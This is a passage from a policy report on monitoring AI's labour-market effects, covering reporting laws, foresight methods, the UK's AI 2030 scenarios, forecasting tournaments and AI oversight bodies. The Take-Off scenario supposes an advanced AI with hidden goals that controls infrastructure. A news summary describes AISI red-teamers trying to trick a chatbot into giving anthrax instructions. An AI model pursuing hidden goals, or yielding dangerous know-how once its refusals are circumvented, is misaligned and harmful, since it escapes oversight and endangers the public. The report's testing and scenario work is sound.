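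These data would help compare regions or age groups, and the department could publish a combined database that no single provider can produce. But to protect trade secrets, the bill bans identifying employers. Officials therefore couldn't link AI use to hiring at particular firms, which is the information that would best show how AI affects jobs.

Voluntary reporting attracts an unrepresentative group of firms. The Labor Department has been seeking data-sharing agreements with technology companies and other large firms, and The Conference Board warns that firms with sensitive job losses may decline to take part. Suppose 20 out of 100 firms have cut hiring because of AI. If half of the other 80 share their data but only five of the 20 do, the department will find cuts at 11% of participating firms, although the figure for all 100 is 20%.

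Compulsory reporting avoids that problem but creates another if the law requires firms to report something they don't know. New York's bill, described in the State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), would require publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees to report how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, how many jobs it had created, and how many posts they had left empty because of it.

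Suppose 12 people leave a call centre in a year and the company hires only four replacements, having both installed an AI system and lost a large client. It could honestly attribute anything from none to all of the eight lost jobs to AI. Two firms that behaved identically could therefore file opposite reports, and fear of bad publicity would lead many to report numbers close to zero.

A better law would require employers to report facts they can count, such as how many people they hired into each occupation, how many left, and which tasks AI now does. Statisticians could then estimate AI's effect by comparing firms. Voluntary agreements are still useful for testing questions and formats, because officials can change the agreements quickly. Once officials know which data they need, only a legal duty to report will reliably get it from firms with something to hide.

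### What governments hardly measure

Most of these proposals count jobs, hours and AI use. A customer service worker who keeps the same job and pay may still find the work much worse if software chooses every call, times every break and suggests every sentence. The European Working Conditions Survey asks about the pace of work and how much control people have over it, but it runs only about every five years. A few such questions in a quarterly survey, alongside one on AI use, would show much sooner whether AI was making jobs better or worse.

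Dependence on AI is harder to detect, because people who rely on it can perform well until it fails. It can be measured by testing how they perform without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did this with doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Hospitals, schools and public agencies could repeat such checks regularly on a sample of their work. Outages also show which services can continue without AI, and Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect data on how long AI outages last, as the UK's financial regulator does for payment systems.

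Polls often ask whether people trust AI or worry about it. For example, Goodger and Wierzbicka cite a finding that 41% of European workers who use AI are concerned that it will displace them. Such answers don't show whether people rely on AI when they should, since someone who calls AI untrustworthy may still copy its answers without checking them. Governments could learn more by inserting known errors into a sample of AI-drafted decisions, before anyone acts on them, and recording what share of the errors the responsible officials catch. If that share fell from year to year, human review would be becoming a weaker safeguard, even if officials still signed every decision.

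## What does technology foresight add, and how reliable is it?

Monitoring covers only what someone has decided to measure. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, no statistical office counted the hours that AI agents worked, because hardly anyone used agents. Governments use technology foresight to catch such changes early. Predictions about AI, including those of skilled forecasters, have a poor record. Foresight is more useful for finding weaknesses in a policy and choosing what to monitor than for predicting what will happen.

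Of the main foresight methods, horizon scanning lists possible changes, a Delphi survey summarizes expert opinion, and scenarios describe a few contrasting futures. Forecasting tournaments produce probabilities that anyone can later check against events.

### Horizon scanning

British civil servants use horizon scanning to look beyond the current Parliament, according to the Government Office for Science. A team picks a topic and a time span, then searches research papers, patents, company announcements and specialist forums for signals of change. It writes a short note on each signal, groups related ones, and judges how good the evidence is and how much would change if the signal grew. Officials who know the policy area then decide what to do about the shortlisted signals.

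Suppose a labour ministry's horizon-scanning team notices a job advert for a "manager of agents", a small insurer that has stopped taking on trainees, and a union dispute over software that assigns phone calls. Although each means little alone, together they might suggest that firms are removing the jobs in which people learn to handle claims. The ministry could then add a question about trainees to its next survey of employers.

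Most weak signals turn out not to matter. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 signals, ten of which will matter. If it picks out eight of those ten and 5% of the rest, its shortlist will have about 58 entries, of which only about one in seven will matter. A signal can therefore justify a cheap next step, such as a survey question, but it is too weak a basis for a new law.

*Models of Horizon Scanning*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, explains that scanning can be continuous, regular but infrequent (every five years, for example), or done on request. Every five years is too slow for AI, because a government that scanned in 2021 and again in 2026 would have missed the release of ChatGPT and most of its spread.

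Many organisations now scan for new technologies. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on a review of 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, ranging from the work of single government units to international projects. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which combined 64 openly available exercises, contributed to the review. The technologies it identifies include quantum computing, advanced materials and bioengineering. The OECD says that early signals are hard to interpret and calls for robust standards.

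The number of exercises shows only that scanning is common. To test whether it works, researchers would have to review old scans and count how many signals grew into something important and how many important changes the scanners missed.

Horizon scanners increasingly use AI to read more material than a team of people could. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), based on a survey of 167 specialists in 55 countries, found that most already used AI in their work but worried about its reliability. A source invented by AI is especially harmful in horizon scanning, because a weak signal may rest on only one or two documents. If many governments used the same few models, they might all overlook the same things.

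The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* sets out steps for working out how signals would affect one another, which a list of them doesn't show. After scanning, experts draw a "futures wheel", which traces the consequences of a change and then the consequences of those. In a cross-impact analysis, they judge whether each development would make the others more or less likely. They then build scenarios from the results.

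### Delphi surveys

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without holding a meeting, where a senior or talkative person can sway everyone else. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and each expert can revise their answers. The organisers usually repeat this process two or three times.

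For example, twenty experts might estimate the year in which insurers will settle half of all claims without a person involved. In the first round, the median answer is 2031, and the middle half of the answers range from 2028 to 2040. An expert who answered 2040 explains that in many countries a named employee must sign each refusal. After reading this, several others choose later dates. The median moves to 2033, and the middle half narrows to 2030 to 2037.

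The point about the signature law is probably more useful to a government than the new median, because the government can check the law and decide whether to change it. The narrower range is harder to interpret. The experts may have learned something, or they may have moved towards the group because they disliked being outliers. If they all share a mistaken assumption, more rounds will make them look more certain without making them more accurate.

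### The UK's AI scenarios

The simplest way to build scenarios is to choose two uncertainties and give each two extreme outcomes, which makes four combinations. The Government Office for Science gives an example in which the UK either leads or follows in innovation, and nations are either open or closed.

Two uncertainties were too few for AI, so in 2023 the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, how widely people use AI, and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or contradictory. This test might rule out, for example, a future in which AI hardly improves but every firm lets it work unsupervised. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

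The vote did not select the five most likely futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* acknowledges that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, so they may have missed some evidence. It also warns that parts might soon be out of date.

The June 2026 update has six uncertainties because it now separates labour displacement from adoption. The Government Office for Science scores each from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale mark the plausible limits for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026. Whether a high score is good depends on the uncertainty. It means wide competition under "distribution", safer systems under "security", and more people losing work under "displacement".

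| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and current AI designs reach their limits. A fall in the AI market that year slows the British economy without causing a recession. Firms give AI little autonomy, and job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine work.

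Progress also slows in Open Frontier, this time because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, so both firms and criminals can adopt AI cheaply. Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of them find other work, often at much lower pay.

In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that take a person a month. Laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment is stable, and wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s.

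AI becomes equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market and firms automate suddenly from 2029. Only half of the workers AI replaces find new work. Displaced workers and others spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth AI would have brought.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. The most advanced system has hidden goals, and people have already given it control of critical infrastructure.

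Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios leaves out most of them. In every scenario where capability scores 3 or higher, adoption scores 4 or 5, so the most important omission is a future with very capable AI and low adoption. The office acknowledges that such a future is possible. In late 2026, AI was improving fast on capability tests while three quarters of American workplaces reported no use of it. A department that uses the scenarios should add one in which the gap between capability and adoption persists, and consider what would happen if it then closed within a year or two.

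The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government. This lets officials test a policy against a scenario that doesn't already include it, but it makes the futures less realistic, because a government facing the unemployment in the Transformation Economy scenario would surely act.

### A stress test of retraining grants

A stress test checks how a policy would work in each scenario. Suppose the UK plans to offer £5,000 to any office worker who loses a job, to pay for a course in using AI at work. The budget is £200 million a year, enough for 40,000 people. The table shows how the plan would work in two scenarios with equally capable AI. The applicant numbers are invented, and the rest follows the office's descriptions.

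| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants each year | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Share that the budget covers | 80% | 10% |
| Work available afterwards | Many new jobs, including in overseeing AI | New jobs for only half of those replaced |
| Value of a course in using AI | High, because people direct and check AI agents | Low, because agents complete whole projects and most new jobs need manual skill or personal contact |
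| People the grant misses | Those who keep jobs that have become harder and less rewarding | Young people who cannot get a first job |
| Public finances | Rising wages bring in more tax | Revenue from income tax falls while welfare spending rises |

The government could let people use the grant for other occupations, such as care work or construction, and accept applicants who have never had a job. These changes would cost little and improve the plan in both futures. Officials who expected only Augmented Growth would have had less reason to think of them.

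Other measures are worthwhile mainly in the Transformation Economy scenario. Covering every applicant in that scenario would cost £2 billion a year, but the money would be of little use if colleges had no places. Job losses come suddenly, and colleges may not be able to hire teachers and find classrooms quickly enough. The government could agree with colleges in advance how they would expand and who would pay.

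The test also shows the limits of retraining. If 400,000 people take courses and there are only 200,000 jobs for them, better courses mostly change who gets those jobs, and the other 200,000 people still need an income. A ministry that learns this in 2027 has time to work on unemployment benefits as well.

The Government Office for Science recommends two related exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. In the second exercise, they test a plan against shocks, such as a trusted policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. For the retraining plan, a shock might be the collapse of the largest training company.

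None of these exercises can tell a minister how much to spend on preparing for Transformation Economy. That depends on how likely it is.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments are designed to produce probabilities and to identify who estimates them well. The organisers write questions with exact conditions and dates, such as whether an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given year. Participants give probabilities, which they can revise, and the organisers score each forecast once the answer is known.

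The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, people do best by stating the probability they believe.

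In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
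|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% would get a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts did better than the superforecasters but were still far from expecting the result. However, the four misses are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong.

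The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air.

Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

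This result strengthens the case for monitoring, because a government can't extend a trend that nobody has recorded. Regular data on AI adoption may help it predict next year's adoption as accurately as a panel of talented people could. But extrapolation fails when the trend changes, which is often when a government most needs a warning.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters changed each other's views little over four months of argument, even though they were rewarded for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. A government therefore can't yet settle disputes about catastrophic risk by relying on the forecasters who were most accurate over the last few years.

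Tournaments are a poor fit for questions about human extinction because the stakes are extreme and feedback comes slowly, if at all. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) made this argument before these results came in. Questions about jobs are more suitable. For example, forecasters can find out within a year whether junior vacancies in accountancy have fallen by a fifth, which is soon enough for them to learn from the result and for officials to learn which forecasters to trust.

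### Past predictions about AI and jobs

In the most famous estimate of automation's effect on jobs, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford found that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from these judgements and official job descriptions, the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The descriptions included how much dexterity, originality and persuasion each occupation required. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%.

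Frey and Osborne's 47% figure measured jobs' exposure to automation. They estimated what technology could do within perhaps a decade or two, a period that could run to 2033, and did not try to predict how many jobs firms would actually automate. Many readers took the figure as a measure of displacement, and newspapers often reported it as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. American payrolls instead grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to more than 155 million in 2025.

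Other researchers soon questioned it even as a measure of exposure. People with the same job title do different work, and many do some tasks that are hard to automate. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used data on individual workers' tasks and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

The ranking of occupations has held up less well than the total. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 79% for drivers of heavy lorries, 8% for graphic designers and 4% for developers of software applications. By 2026 most lorries still had drivers. Goldman Sachs, meanwhile, listed graphic design among the occupations where AI was holding back employment, and firms were hiring fewer young software developers. A government that had used the ranking to advise school leavers might have steered them towards the occupations that AI affected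 first.

Leaders of AI companies made bolder predictions, with dates. In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment within five years and said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. A year later he stressed that people whose jobs were 90% automated could concentrate on the other 10% and produce far more. In June 2026 he returned to his earlier theme, writing that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

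Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, changed his mind more clearly. In May 2026 he said that AI would not cause a global "jobs apocalypse" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026). He also said that his company had been roughly right about the technology but very wrong about its social and economic effects, according to *美国科技巨头态度突变* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. In June he said he was "delighted to be wrong" (Schwartz, *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, 2026). By August he was discussing why adoption had been slower than he expected (Puri, *Sam Altman Admits He Was 'Wrong' About AI*, 2026).

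*AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief also retreated from comments about automating office work. Expectations changed outside AI companies too. 凤凰网科技 cites a survey in which the share of chief executives expecting AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026.

These reversals are weak evidence about the future. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still prove right. For American unemployment to reach even 10% by then, about ten million more people would have to be out of work, an extraordinary rise of roughly 240,000 a month from December 2026. The executives also have commercial reasons for what they say. The economist David Autor suggested to the Wall Street Journal that they may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing, and may also have realised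 that saying their product will wreck the economy is bad for business.

Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, relies on data instead. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, and that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His evidence counts against the claim that AI was already replacing experienced office workers on a large scale. It is less informative about graduates looking for a first job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, and these graduates have not had one.

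In these cases, AI passed difficult tests sooner than people predicted but eliminated jobs more slowly. A few famous predictions don't establish a rule, and some were also too optimistic about the technology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. But the pattern is a reason not to infer job losses directly from test results, or to assume that slow job losses mean slow technical progress.

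### Can scenarios be wrong, and does anyone use them?

Critics object that scenarios can't be checked for accuracy in this way. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave numbers, so anyone can measure their errors. The British office gave no likelihoods for its five futures, so whatever happens in 2030, it can point to a scenario that included some of it. Without probabilities, a department may also give a vivid but unlikely scenario, such as Take-Off, as much attention as a dull but likely one.

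Practitioners reply that scenarios are meant to expose weaknesses in a plan, as the retraining example did, and should be judged by whether they do. They argue that if officials were told that one future had a 40% chance and the others 15% each, many would plan only for the first, although the others are more likely in total. The experts' probabilities might also be no better than those in the 2022 tournament.

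The reply is convincing about testing a plan but not about funding one, because a finance ministry can't prepare fully for five futures at once. The minister can decide on the agreement with colleges without a precise probability, by judging whether Transformation Economy is likely enough for the expected savings to exceed the cost. A forecasting panel could help with that judgement. Scenarios and probabilities therefore work better together, and the office could have kept its scenarios unchanged and invited forecasters to assess them separately.

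Even without probabilities, scenarios can be wrong if they contradict themselves, leave out an important future or become implausible. The office renamed its 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" in the 2026 update, because it now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively even if progress slowed. It also cut the capability score of "AI Wild West" from 3 to 1 when it turned that scenario into "Open Frontier", and raised the adoption score of the scenario that became "Transformation Economy" from 3 to 5. Changes like these let outsiders see where the original work no longer holds, whether because of events or because the office changed its mind.

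The complaint that governments seldom use foresight is harder to answer. The OECD (2023) calls the distance between foresight expertise and its use in policy the "impact gap". In 2016, for example, a British government exercise called Cygnus tested how the country would cope with a severe influenza pandemic and found that its preparations were not sufficient. When the coronavirus arrived in 2020, the government had not completed many of the resulting recommendations.

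The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its AI scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios to test its strategy. The department refined them using interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI specialists. It treated very capable AI as a certainty, which saved time but left the strategy untested against a future in which AI progress slows and hospitals have already paid for systems that never work as promised.

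The example shows that a department used the scenarios, but it doesn't identify a decision that changed as a result. Better evidence would be easy to collect. Officials could write down what they intend to do before a stress test, and a year later someone could check what they did differently. Fraunhofer ISI recommends that the European Commission make someone responsible for coordinating scanning and linking it with the people who use the results. Without that link, decision-makers may never read even an accurate warning.

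### Using scenarios to choose what to monitor

The British guidance tells officials to ask what they would have to measure to know which scenario the world was moving towards. Foresight and monitoring help each other most at this step. The five scenarios are detailed enough to suggest several signs to look for.

| Sign | In 2026 | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones | About 3 months | Close to zero: Open Frontier. About 18 months: Transformation Economy |
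| Share of UK firms using AI | About a quarter | About half: Augmented Growth. Most firms: Transformation Economy or Take-Off |
| Pay in occupations exposed to AI | Studies disagree | Strong growth: Augmented Growth. Falling pay: Transformation Economy |
| Share of displaced workers who find new jobs | No regular official figure for AI | About half: Transformation Economy or Take-Off |
| Delay between developing the best systems and releasing them publicly | No regular official figure | Six months or more, with government control: Take-Off |

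A sign is most useful when it would look different in different scenarios. Suppose officials consider Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy equally likely, and then AI adoption rises quickly. They would expect this in both scenarios, so it should hardly change their view. Now suppose that fewer than 60% of displaced office workers are finding a job within six months. If officials think there was a 60% chance of seeing this in Transformation Economy and only a 10% chance in Augmented Growth, the odds become six to one in favour of Transformation Economy, a probability of about 86%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough, but the calculation shows why a government should not just collect whatever data are easiest to get.

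An ordinary recession would also make it harder to find work, so officials would need to compare occupations exposed to AI with others. They should also be careful in interpreting the clearest change so far, the fall in hiring of young people for exposed jobs. It fits the early stages of Transformation Economy, where entry-level recruitment collapses, but junior hiring also falls in Slow Burn, the mildest scenario. To tell these scenarios apart, a government needs to know whether the young people who were not hired find comparable work elsewhere and whether the losses spread to experienced staff.

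Agreeing in advance how to respond to each sign makes the signs harder to ignore. Horizon scanning should also continue, because the signs come from five imagined futures and the real future may differ from all of them.

Monitoring can also show that a set of scenarios needs replacing. In the two slowest scenarios, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that take an experienced person days. METR already puts the time horizon of public models at 27 hours, or more than three working days. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI completes month-long projects by 2030. If METR's trend continues, AI will be able to do this by autumn 2027, at least for well-defined software tasks. But the effects on employment still look most like those in Slow Burn. The office took two and a half years to update its first set of scenarios, and it should probably update this one sooner.

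## Which institutions do this work, and what do they need?

Capability tests, surveys and scenarios all go out of date, so a government that wants to monitor AI needs permanent staff to keep redoing them. Testing needs people who understand advanced models, while tracking jobs needs economists with access to confidential records. Most governments have therefore given the two tasks to different bodies, few of which can require AI developers to give them anything.

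| Body | Main work | Size | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests advanced models | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Nothing |
| AI Economics Institute (UK) | Studies AI's effects on the economy | About £10 million a year in new money | Nothing |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Tests models and helps to develop standards | Up to $10 million in its first budget | Nothing |
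| Bureau of Labor Statistics (US) | Produces statistics on jobs and prices | About $700 million a year | Little, because most of its surveys are voluntary |
| Government Accountability Office (US) | Audits federal programmes and assesses technology for Congress | About $800 million a year | Records from federal agencies, but rarely from AI developers |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Documents, access to models and changes to them |
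| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | Researches and tests AI safety | S$50 million at its founding in 2022 | Nothing |

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release, looks for ways to make them safer, and briefs ministers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they switched to a custom algorithm.

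People who can do this work could earn far more elsewhere. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, while leading AI companies paid experienced researchers several times as much. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The chance to study unreleased models from several rival companies is probably part of the attraction. Staff also have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

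The institute's funding has grown quickly. The 2025 spending review pledged it £240 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million on 24 October, without specifying how many years it covers. Spread over three years, the new money would add £40 million a year, or about 60% of the current annual budget.

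AISI is part of a ministry and has ready access to the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. At the end of November, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their open *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

But AISI isn't a regulator. If it found a model too dangerous to release, it could tell the company and ministers but could not stop the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

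### The AI Economics Institute

The UK's Treasury and technology ministry launched the AI Economics Institute in June 2026, with the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as chair. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) tasks it with gathering evidence on AI's economic effects and developing models and scenarios. For the first, its staff might find out how many call centres use AI agents and what happened to the people who worked there. For the second, they might estimate how much income tax the country would lose if every call centre used AI agents.

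In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) plans regular indicators and dashboards for the whole of government, broken down by region, sector and group of workers. It also wants to link public records with company data, including data on how customers use AI models. It criticises existing economic models for relying on untested assumptions about adoption and how workers move between jobs.

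The institute will advise ministers but not set policy, and it has to persuade others to share data. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to tell it how they use AI at work. LinkedIn supplies data on skills and hiring. The tax authority and the Office for National Statistics will "explore" with the institute what data they could share. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to share "insights" about AI use in the UK, partly by building on what they already publish. This promise falls well short of providing monthly usage totals for each business customer, which would let the institute compare AI use with hiring.

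Two official figures for the institute's funding look inconsistent, but the larger is probably a total for a little over two years. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. *Labour Market* (Fookes and Western, 2026), a parliamentary question and a minister's answer dated 30 November, gives the additional money for the institute as £23 million. The institute might, for example, receive £3 million in the rest of the financial year to March 2027 and £10 million in each of the next two, which would take it to March 2029, when the government's current plans for day-to-day spending end. Neither announcement sets out this timetable, so it is only an inference.

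Other countries may be able to share some of the work. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* includes a plan to open the institute to cooperation with the rest of the G7. Agreeing on common definitions of AI use would be a good first project.

### Bodies in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest American equivalent of AISI. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but doesn't regulate companies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models before release. It doesn't need a company's agreement to test open-weight models, so in 2025 its staff could download several from the Chinese company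 DeepSeek and publish a critical evaluation.

The Labor Department is responsible for monitoring AI's effects on work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses and run scenario exercises. Under the plan, the hub would draw on data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau, so the quality of its work depends on their surveys.

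The BLS is far larger than any AI institute, but nearly all its money pays for existing statistics. Two events in 2025 also showed that it is vulnerable to political interference and funding lapses. In August, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. In October, a government shutdown stopped the household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

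The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has better protection from the president because it works for Congress. It set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO can sue a federal agency that withholds records, but it generally cannot sue a private developer to obtain them. Its 2025 estimates of generative AI's environmental effects were uncertain, partly because companies reported few details of their energy and water use.

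### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own specialist body for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Before then, members voting on projects such as supersonic airliners had to rely for technical advice on the executive branch, which often wanted the projects.

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw OTA's work. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, sent drafts to reviewers, and set out several policy options without recommending one. OTA published about 750 reports. Some addressed questions that are still debated today, including *Automation of America's Offices* (1985) and a 1986 study of how to find new work for adults displaced by technology. OTA's 1983 review of the evidence on lie detectors contributed to the debate that led Congress to restrict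 employers' use of them in 1988.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government. They wanted to begin with Congress's own staff, and OTA, with about 140 employees and a budget of $22 million, was an easy target. Critics said its studies often took more than a year and could arrive too late for the votes they were meant to inform. They also said GAO or the National Academies could do the same work. Some conservatives had distrusted OTA since the 1980s, when it published sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save it, but Congress withdrew OTA's funding at the end of September 1995.

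The complaint that OTA was slow was fair, and it would be more serious now, when several generations of AI models can appear during an eighteen-month study. But closing OTA saved very little, because its budget was about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, or just under $50 million in today's money.

When the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, Congress lost a permanent staff who could explain a technology to both parties and who kept their expertise between crises. The National Academies still write reports for Congress, but someone usually has to commission and pay for each one. The Government Accountability Office began doing technology assessments in 2002.

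The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a founding law and a bipartisan board, and the British and German parliaments set up similar offices around 1990 that still exist. Congress nevertheless stopped funding OTA, apparently because too few members relied on its work to defend its budget. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

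A revived OTA would not be enough to track AI, because it produced one-off assessments.

### The European Union, Singapore and international work

The EU has the strongest legal powers of these governments. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require changes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model.

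These powers concern safety and fundamental rights, and don't give the office a role in counting jobs. The Commission has planned an expert group on AI and jobs, but such groups only give advice and cannot require employers to supply data. Goodger and Wierzbicka's argument for a dedicated EU capacity to track AI's effect on work therefore still holds.

Singapore has no frontier AI developer and is too small a market to dictate terms to one. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. Its most useful contribution is work that larger countries tend to neglect. In 2025, for example, it led other countries' institutes in a joint test of models' safeguards in ten languages. Singapore also has an advantage in tracking jobs, because people selected for its labour force survey are legally required to answer.

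Countries without such an institute can use the International AI Safety Report, a review of published research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and some 30 governments nominate members of its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it doesn't include tests of unreleased models, and an annual review is too slow to warn of a new capability.

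### In-house or contracted out?

A government can show its own staff classified information and change the question they are working on halfway through a project. Staff also remember what went wrong on earlier projects. Outside firms are easier to hire for a few months of specialised work. AISI uses both, employing researchers permanently and bringing in a security firm to help build its hardest simulated network. The EU's AI Office relies more on contractors, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

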